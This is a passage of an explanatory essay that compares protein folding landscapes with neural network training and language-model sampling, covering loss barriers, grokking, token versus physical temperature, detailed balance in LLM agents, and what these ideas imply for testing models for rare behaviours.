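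The network can get around the barrier if it has a third hidden unit that does not yet contribute to the output. The third unit can copy the first and gradually take over its contribution. The first unit can then change its weight from 1 to −1 and take over from the second. Finally, the second unit can change its weight from −1 to 1 and take over from the third. The output remains the absolute value of x throughout.

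Barriers tend to be lower in larger networks, perhaps partly because these networks have more spare units. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) reports this trend from estimates of barrier height in small and large networks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that real barriers can exist in narrow networks, where two training algorithms may end in separate regions of zero loss.

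### The same question for large language models

For language models with billions of weights, the most direct evidence concerns straight lines. As *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains, a straight line between two networks usually stays low only if they shared the early part of their training or if someone has first rearranged their units to match. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, did the rearranging for pairs of models with up to about 7 billion weights. They reordered hidden units and rotated the models' internal coordinates, among other changes that leave a model's outputs the same. They define the barrier as

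highest loss on the line − average loss of the two ends

The table also gives perplexity, which is exp(loss). A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

| Pair of models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching | Perplexity at the ends | Worst perplexity before matching | Worst perplexity after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
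| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13 | 558 | 16 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 11 | about 36,000 | 52 |

So nearly all of the apparent barrier between the Pythia models came from the arrangement of their units. The result for OLMo is less clear, because the remaining barrier might be real or might be avoidable with a better rearrangement or a curved path.

The small barrier measured for Pythia may also be a slight underestimate. Li and Shen used text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to find the best match, and then measured the loss on other text from the same collection. Perplexity drops to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the matched line, well below its value at either end, so the matching probably also adapted the intermediate models to this kind of text.

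A low loss on the line didn't preserve the models' abilities either. The original Pythia-1B scored 84 percent on a test of science questions. The model that Li and Shen made by combining the matched pair scored 64 percent, although the barrier between that pair was only 0.23.

### Level paths that training does not follow

Even if a level path exists, training may never take it. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) found that the loss surface around such paths curves more sharply towards the middle than near the ends. The path is like a valley with a level floor that narrows towards the middle. Noise keeps pushing the network up the walls, so it spends less time where the valley is narrow.

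This is the effect of entropy, which also favours the unfolded states of a protein. Suppose the loss at position y along the valley is ½g(y)x², where x is the distance from the valley floor and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. By the Boltzmann rule, the population at y is proportional to 1/√g(y), which corresponds to a free energy of

F(y) = (T/2) × ln g(y)

The paper leaves out the factor of one half, but this doesn't affect its argument. One steeper direction barely changes the population, but a network has many directions. If the walls are 10 percent steeper in 100 of them, the population falls by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117, even though the floor is no higher.

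To observe this effect, the group placed an image classifier partway along a path and trained it, moving it back onto the path after every 15 steps. It drifted towards the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. It drifted faster when a larger learning rate or smaller batches made training noisier. These experiments covered only image classifiers and paths found by two search methods. Other paths between the same networks might be wider.

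### Networks that stay in one state

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* that the improvement is delayed until the network crosses a barrier.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a simple network with three layers, 170 weights and only linear units, which had to learn two features of artificial data. Training included a penalty on large weights. When the penalty was strong, the network learned only the stronger feature. They then weakened the penalty enough that the network could learn both, and continued training. It stayed with one feature for about 5,500 passes through the data before it suddenly learned the second. Networks that started from random weights learned both in about 10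 passes.

Next they measured the escape time at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. With temperature proportional to η/B, the exponential escape law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with B/η. A straight-line fit had an R² (the share of the variation it explains) of 0.991, and its slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 in units of loss. If the escape time had instead followed a power of the learning rate, the same fit at these five rates would have had an R² of about 0.91. The data therefore favour the exponential law, though only over a tenfold range of temperature.

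The paper's theory is weaker. It puts the height of the barrier on the easiest route at 0.003 and attributes the fiftyfold gap to entropy and curvature, but the paper's equations give a height of about 0.028. By the same equations, the state with one feature has a slightly lower penalised loss than the state with both, so the one-feature state should not be the metastable one at this setting.

The experiment is still good evidence that a network can stay in one state for a long time and leave it at random. It is less certain that grokking normally happens this way. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started the network in the trapped state, and networks with random starting weights did not get trapped. They also reproduced the typical gap between training and test error, using only 25 training examples, but again started the network in the trapped state. Other researchers have proposed that grokking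 involves an entropy barrier or a slow, glass-like relaxation instead.

There is also evidence of trapping in a real language model, though an old one (BERT, from 2018). *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many copies of BERT after further training to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the initial weights of the last layer.

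The copies performed similarly on ordinary test questions but had learned different rules. Some relied heavily on shared words, so they tended to conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the dog was scared by the cat. Others paid more attention to grammar. The loss stayed low along a straight line between two copies with the same rule, but rose between copies with different rules.

A low-loss path could still go around such a barrier, so changes during training are stronger evidence. Juneja and colleagues tracked copies through continued training on a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Some copies near the boundary between the two groups moved into the larger group, while those well inside either group became more firmly part of it. Longer training therefore probably would not have corrected most of the copies that used the poorer rule.

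### A landscape of algorithms

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) applies the idea of barriers to the algorithms a network might learn. Each point in this "semantic landscape" is one algorithm, such as memorising the examples or using a general rule. The height of a point is the algorithm's fallibility, which is a measure of how far its output probabilities are from the correct ones, summed over all possible inputs. During training, the network hops from one algorithm to another, and Gokhale assumes the hopping rates follow the exponential escape law.

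For language models, Gokhale adds the trap model of glasses, in which high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones. The probability of a wait of length τ then falls off as τ^−(1+μ), where μ depends on the temperature and the spread of barrier heights. If μ is below 1, very long waits are so common that the average wait is infinite. Gokhale also assumes that fallibility is inversely proportional to the number of barriers crossed. It then falls with the number of training steps S as

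fallibility ∝ S^−μ

Published results on how language models improve with more data suggest a μ of about 0.1. Halving the fallibility would then take about a thousand (2^10) times as many steps.

Gokhale compared the theory only with results that others had already published. The theory reproduces the power laws by which language models improve, and the way grokking gets faster with more training data. These matches are weak support for barriers, because Gokhale chose the assumptions to fit such results. Gokhale's theory and a rival theory without barriers also both predict that loss falls with the same exponent for data and for training time. Gokhale did not identify the algorithms of a real language model, measure a barrier between two of them, or measure how long a model takes to cross one.

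### A test leaves the weights fixed

Even if language models have high barriers between them in parameter space, the chance that n independent completions all miss a behaviour is still (1 − q)^n, and the only weights that affect the elicitation probability q are those of the tested model. If every neighbouring setting of the weights had a much higher loss, the tested model would still give each answer with the same probability. A copy of BERT that relies on shared words will show its mistake when an evaluator gives it a suitable pair of sentences, however high the barrier between it and the better copies.

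The same is true of long conversations and agent runs. These can get stuck, but the text changes during a run while the weights stay fixed.

The weights are more like a protein's amino-acid sequence than its shape. Evolution changes the sequence, as training changes the weights. If all the intermediate sequences between two proteins are useless, evolution may never turn one into the other, but this doesn't affect how quickly either protein folds.

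The argument applies only while the weights stay fixed. A system that keeps learning during use moves through parameter space between answers, and a developer who trains a model further after testing it can no longer rely on those results.

Barriers matter to an evaluator who wants to judge a training method rather than a single network. Suppose one training run in five produces a network with a certain behaviour, because the random seed decides which well the run ends in. An evaluator who tests one network has an 80 percent chance of picking one without the behaviour, and drawing more completions from that network won't reveal the behaviour. With ten separately trained networks, the chance that none has it falls to 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A developer who releases only one network can test that one, but a network retrained with a new seed needs its own test.

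### What further training can bring out

An evaluator may also want to know how easily more training would make a rare behaviour common. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, approach this through free energy. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, the program rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The ideal result is

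p_new(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. β sets the strength of the penalty and acts as a temperature. Dorman and colleagues used the same kind of tilted distribution to find stories that were hard to read.

Suppose a behaviour appears in one answer in a million and earns 1 point more than any other answer. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it then appears in about 2 percent of answers. Halving this training setting to β = 0.05 raises the factor to exp(20), and the behaviour then appears in 99.8 percent of answers. Barriers in parameter space play no part in this change.

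The formula describes where ideal training would end. In a real run, the program can reward a behaviour only if it appears in a sampled answer, and a sample of 10,000 answers from the original model would probably not include a one-in-a-million behaviour.

Li and Liu therefore ask which behaviours a model can produce within a limited number of attempts. They call training elicitation if it only makes such behaviours more frequent, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach, for example through search, tools or new information. They describe some behaviours as behind "barriers", meaning that the model can produce them only through a series of improbable intermediate steps.

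When answers are sampled independently, such a barrier is just a low probability. The steps help only if the program can recognise and save partial progress, as in multilevel splitting. If there are six steps and each succeeds one time in ten, saving progress reduces the attempts needed from a million to about 60. Li and Liu ran no experiments, and they describe terms such as "barrier" as shorthand, not as claims about thermodynamics.

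Their distinction helps evaluators interpret tests that use further training. If a behaviour becomes common after brief training on rewards alone, the model could probably already produce it, or at least some of the steps towards it. If the training used written examples of the behaviour, the model may have learned it from them. To separate these cases, an evaluator can look for the behaviour in a much larger sample from the original model.

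Barriers in parameter space may prevent further training from bringing out a behaviour, because training changes the weights in small steps from a single starting point. Someone who stopped training Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped network after 1,000 passes might have concluded that it could not learn the second feature, although a network that started with random weights learned it in 10. An evaluator could try several starting points or a higher learning rate before concluding that a network cannot learn a behaviour.

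### Sampling the weights themselves

To study the whole range of networks that would fit the data, researchers can give each setting of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T) and try to sample from that distribution. They can't draw the weights one at a time, as a language model draws tokens, so they generally use local samplers such as Langevin dynamics.

These samplers can get trapped for the same reason a simulated protein can. Di Carlo and colleagues' results suggest this could happen even where a level path leads out of the well, because a noisy process tends to turn back where the path narrows.

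A sampler doesn't always need to visit distant wells, though. The units in a hidden layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10^158 ways, all of which produce the same outputs, so a sampler that stays with one ordering misses no behaviour by skipping the rest. Checking whether the sampler has covered the different network behaviours is therefore more useful than checking whether it has covered the space of weights.

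Another approach is to collect varied networks along low-loss paths, which *Model Merging* (2026) describes as an efficient alternative to training many networks separately. Training from new random seeds takes more compute, but it can reach wells that a single sampler would miss, as it did with BERT. However, the share of runs that end in each well may not match the well's equilibrium population, because that share depends on where training starts and which direction it first takes.

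## Do language models have an energy, a temperature and an equilibrium?

For a protein, one theory connects energy, temperature and equilibrium. The Boltzmann rule gives the equilibrium populations from the energy and temperature, and the height of a barrier gives a rough escape time. A language model has a counterpart to each of these terms, but the counterparts aren't related in the same way, so its "energy" or "temperature" tells us much less about whether it gets stuck.

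### An energy computed from the probability

The Boltzmann rule also works backwards. If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), one can define

E(x) = −ln p(x)

The probability is then exp(−E(x)), as the rule requires at a temperature of 1. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that this energy is a sum over tokens, since the probability of a text is a product over tokens. But anything with a probability has an energy in this sense, and the energy only restates the probability. For example, each face of a fair die has an energy of ln 6 because its probability is 1/6.

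Chemists calculate the energy of a protein's shape from the positions of its atoms, without knowing how often the protein takes that shape. They then use the Boltzmann rule to predict how often it does, and use the same energy to calculate the forces that move the atoms in a simulation. For a language model, the energy of a text is calculated from the text's probability, so it can't be used to predict that probability. Dai and Du describe this as a trade-off, in which a model that writes one token at a time lacks a separate energy function for whole texts but produces an exact sample in a single pass.

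The definition is still useful for comparing single texts with behaviours. A behaviour covers many texts, so it has a free energy of −ln q, where q is its elicitation probability. Suppose a model gives one fixed refusal with probability 0.01, and apologises in a million different wordings with probability 10^−7 each. Each apology has an energy of 16.1, compared with 4.6 for the refusal. But together the apologies make up 10 percent of answers, so their free energy is only 2.3. The unfolded state of a protein can likewise have a lower free energy than the folded state because it includes many more conformations.

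Neither quantity determines how often a sampler moves between behaviours, because the barriers also depend on the moves the sampler can make. For example, a model may switch often between two behaviours with equal free energies across separate chats, but hardly ever within one long conversation.

### Two meanings of temperature

In physics, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). If the energy of a text x is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives it, this becomes p(x)^(1/T). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/2 therefore squares the probability of every text and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A language model's temperature setting instead applies the power 1/T to each next-token distribution and rescales at every step. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls this myopic.

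Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B there is only one. Each text that starts with A therefore has probability 0.06, and the text that starts with B has probability 0.4.

| Sampling rule | Starts with A | Starts with B | Entropy of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | 2.05 |
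| Temperature 1/2, token by token | 69% | 31% | 2.21 |
| Temperature 1/2, whole texts | 18% | 82% | 0.90 |

Token by token, the software compares 0.6² with 0.4² and makes A more likely. For whole texts, the squares of the ten small probabilities add up to 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, which is less than 0.4² = 0.16, so A is less likely. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, in general, the token setting adds up the probabilities of all possible endings and then applies the power, while the physical rule applies the power to each ending and then adds. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the two agree only if the rescaling factors multiply to the same number for every text. In this example, they multiply to 0.052 for texts that start with A and 0.52 for the other text.

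A resembles an unfolded protein, which has many arrangements that are each improbable, and B resembles a folded one. Cooling should favour B, but lowering the token temperature favours A. It also makes the texts more varied, as the last column shows, whereas cooling a physical system in equilibrium never raises its entropy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives another small model in which raising the token temperature lowers the entropy of whole texts. At a token temperature of zero, the software always starts with A and produces a text with a probability of 0.06, although the most probable text has a probability of 0.4.

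Sampling at the physical temperature is possible, but it generally requires a local sampler. Like Dorman and colleagues, Karan and Du use a chain that rewrites an answer from a random position at each step. Sampled this way, models without reinforcement learning nearly matched those with it on a mathematics test and outperformed them on a programming test. Karan and Du warn that such a chain can take exponentially long to settle, and they build answers up in blocks to reduce the problem. A language model sampled at a physical temperature can therefore get trapped, which cannot happen with ordinary sampling.

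### Equilibrium needs states that recur

A protein at equilibrium returns repeatedly to each of its states and spends a fixed long-run share of its time in each, but a growing transcript never repeats, so no single transcript has such a share. We can still measure how often conversations are in a broad class of transcripts, such as refusals, but this frequency may keep changing as the conversations get longer.

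States can recur if the software limits the length of the text. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, consider a model that can read at most K tokens. Once its window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. The model never returns to shorter contexts, but the full windows recur and have a unique long-run distribution.

That distribution doesn't satisfy detailed balance. If the window holds three words, "the cat sat" can become "cat sat down" in one step. The reverse step is impossible because it would have to add a word at the front and remove one from the end. So the chain has a long-run distribution, but no energy that explains its moves.

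The long-run distribution may also be irrelevant in practice. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain's distance from it is multiplied by at most 1 − 2ε every K tokens, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, ε can't exceed about 10^−4,699. Convergence might be much faster than this bound guarantees, but most conversations end before the window fills.

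In a toy network with a window of three binary digits, the group measured convergence directly and found that the chain took about 300 steps to converge at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps. Raising the token temperature can therefore speed up mixing, as heating does in a protein, even though token temperature follows a different rule from physical temperature.

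A system can also stay in one pattern for a long time without having an energy. Suppose a program writes a 1 if the last three digits have an odd sum and a 0 otherwise, but writes the wrong digit about once in a thousand steps. From 000 it keeps writing zeros for about a thousand steps. From 001 it repeats the cycle 001, 011, 110, 100 for about as long, always in the same direction. Both patterns are metastable, but no energy could decrease at every step of a cycle.

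Physicists measure such one-way motion by entropy production, the average logarithm of the ratio of a run's probability to that of its reverse. It is zero at equilibrium. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) defines a version for language models and applies it to short texts by comparing the probability of the sentences in their written order with their probability in reverse order. In GPT-2 and a larger Qwen model, this entropy production tended to be higher for texts in which each sentence describes a consequence of the previous one.

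In *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, Taguchi (2026) confirmed this difference using all 24 orders of four sentences, but disputed its meaning. For some models that can fill in text in any order, Taguchi could compare writing the same text forwards and backwards. That measure is closer to an entropy production, because it is zero for every text if the model is consistent, but it only weakly separated causal from non-causal texts. Sagawa's measure may mostly reflect how improbable a story is when its sentences are reversed, which is little evidence of whether a conversation returns to its earlier states.

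### A word game that seems to have a potential

Some programs do give a language model states that recur. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a word game in which A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on up to Z as 26. The prompt contains a word whose letters add up to 100, such as WIZARDS, and the model has to reply with another. Each prompt contains only one such word, so the replies define a chain without memory.

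Write P(f→g) for the probability that the model replies to word f with word g, and π for the populations at equilibrium. Detailed balance requires

π(f) × P(f→g) = π(g) × P(g→f)

If this holds, each word has a potential V, which plays the part of a free energy:

ln [P(f→g) / P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g)

Two words can always satisfy this equation, because one can choose their potentials to match the ratio. A violation requires a loop of three or more words. Suppose the model moves around a circle of three words, clockwise with probability 0.6 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2. V would have to fall by ln 3 at each clockwise step and still return to its starting value after three steps, which is impossible.

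Song and colleagues collected 20,000 replies from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 and GPT-5 Nano 645. GPT-5 Nano's replies contained 140 loops of three words with moves in both directions between every pair. The forward and reverse probabilities around these loops agreed within the sampling error.

They also studied an agent that proposes formulas to fit a dataset, using 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. They fitted a potential to each formula and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sides of the equation above.

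For comparison, they repeated the analysis with random destinations, and again with artificial data constructed to satisfy detailed balance. They also tested agents whose states were strings of random numbers.

| Task | Pairs with repeated moves both ways | Measured correlation | Random destinations | Detailed balance built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas that fit data | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
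| Words that add up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

These results support a tendency towards detailed balance in the formula task and the main word game. The evidence from the other tests is weaker. Seven pairs can form at most three independent loops and may form none, so almost any data on them would fit a potential. Claude's five words form no loops, because every two-way move is between ATTITUDE and another word.

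The tests also leave out most of the moves. GPT-5 Nano made 9,473 different moves between words, and 8,805 of them never occurred in reverse. The largest violations would be among these one-way moves, but most of those moves happened only once, so many of the reverse moves may be missing by chance.

### Why a favourite word is not a trap

A model would pass these tests perfectly if it ignored the prompt word and always gave word g with probability p(g). Both sides of the detailed-balance equation for words f and g would then be p(f) × p(g), and the potential would be −ln p. Detailed balance also holds if the model may not repeat the prompt word. Such a model produces some words more often than others, but it has no barriers between them, because each reply is practically independent of the prompt. This probably explains part of the agreement that Song and colleagues found.

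Even perfect detailed balance would not show how hard it is to get from one state to another. If moves between two words became a thousand times rarer in both directions, the ratio in the equation and the potentials would stay the same. The group says in its supplement that detailed balance does not constrain this mutual difficulty.

Song and colleagues do describe something that looks like trapping, and they compare it to physical systems that get trapped at low temperature. Once Claude reached ATTITUDE, 3,480 of its 3,542 attempts to continue failed, either because the letter values did not add up to 100 or because it repeated the same word. Gemini went back and forth between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE.

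But Claude's chain stays at ATTITUDE, the most common word at equilibrium. The measured probabilities imply that a chain that keeps its old word after a failed attempt would spend about 98 percent of its time there. In a follow-up test with 100 different starting words, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps. This looks like a funnel with one end state. A tester who never saw PROBLEM would have missed it because it is rare at equilibrium, whereas kinetic trapping would require a word that is common at equilibrium but that the chain seldom reached.

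Song and colleagues propose detailed balance as a universal conjecture about text generation by language models. Their tasks can't establish this because the analysis assumes each step depends only on the current state. They argue that long-running agents have to condense their history anyway, so the approach may suit an agent that keeps only a short summary. It doesn't suit a chat that keeps the whole transcript.

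Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, derive detailed balance for models trained with rewards. But they come close to assuming this result, because they assume that the model already had detailed balance before this training and that the reward for moving between two answers is the difference between their scores.

### Which coordinate shows a barrier?

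How a protein's barrier looks depends on the coordinate used to plot it. Biophysicists can check a coordinate with the committor, which is the probability that a simulation started from a given conformation reaches well B before well A. The committor is 0 in A, 1 in B, and one half where the chain is equally likely to reach either well first. They measure it by starting many short simulations from the same conformation and counting how many reach B before A.

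In the sampler of four-letter strings, the chance of reaching BBBB before AAAA was 3/8 from a string with one B and three As, and one half from a string with two of each. All strings with the same number of Bs have the same committor, so the number of Bs is a good coordinate. A coordinate is poor if, at its supposed barrier, some conformations nearly always go to A and others to B.

Maps of a language model's behaviour usually rest on text embeddings or a grader's scores, and these can show a barrier even when no transition is slow. Suppose a grader rates answers for caution from 0 to 10, and 45 percent score below 4, 45 percent above 6 and 10 percent in between. A plot of −ln p shows two wells with a hump between them. But if the answers come from separate chats, they are independent, so a low-scoring answer is followed by a high-scoring one 45 percent of the time. The hump might come from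 the grader, if it rarely gives middling scores.

A map can also miss a real barrier between two states. "I deleted the backup" and "I did not delete the backup" share most of their words, so an embedding may put them in the same cluster even if runs almost never pass from one state to the other. Cluster labels also depend on when they are taken. Kaplanski assigned runs to clusters mainly from the last 4,000 characters of the transcript, so a label taken just after an insertion reflected the inserted passage more than the model's response to it.

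Evaluators could measure committors for conversations more easily than biophysicists can for proteins, because they can save a transcript and continue it a hundred times. They would still need a reliable definition of the two end states, but not a map of everything in between. If transcripts at the same position on a map had very different committors, the map would be missing something important.

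### When the words are more than shorthand

Words such as "well" and "barrier" can be useful shorthand. "Well" is shorter than "a class of transcripts that runs seldom leave", and the picture has led to sensible practices, such as starting runs from different points. Li and Liu, for example, define basins and barriers relative to a decoding method and a compute budget, rather than as fixed features of a model. This use is harmless unless someone draws a conclusion that depends on the physics, such as that a behaviour missing from a test must be common behind a barrier.

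Claims of that kind need measurements of their own:

| Claim | Measurement that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has two wells | Fresh runs under the same conditions end in both states, and runs followed step by step seldom cross |
| A barrier separates them | Crossings in each direction are much slower than changes within each state, under a stated rule for updating the text |
| An energy governs the moves | Forward and reverse probabilities agree around many loops, including ones with rare moves |
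| Higher temperature helps runs escape | Escape times measured at several settings get shorter as the temperature rises |

Anyone who makes such a claim should also check for memory, because a single escape rate will not describe a state if what happens next depends on how the system entered it.

### Folds that evolution selected

Natural proteins and language models also have different origins. Many natural proteins have a funnel, unlike most random chains, because evolution selected sequences that reliably reach one useful fold. (Alpha-lytic protease is a partial exception, since selection seems to have favoured a fold that lasts because of a barrier.)

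The usual training objective for language models preserves the variety in the training text, because the loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation the same probability as it has in that text. If half of the stories with a certain opening end happily and half end badly, the best possible model gives each kind of ending a probability of one half. A model that always chose the happy ending would have a much higher loss.

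Later training with rewards can concentrate probability on a few preferred answers, which is more like selection for a fold. But the rewards usually depend on the quality of an answer or success at a task, not on where two copies of a model end up after sixty messages of free conversation. The "spiritual bliss" that several models reach in such conversations is therefore probably a by-product.

A random chain isn't a good guide to such conversations either, because training has shaped the model's weights and the text of each conversation constrains what comes next. We can't infer from either kind of protein how many end states to expect from a model, so evaluators have to run the model to find out.
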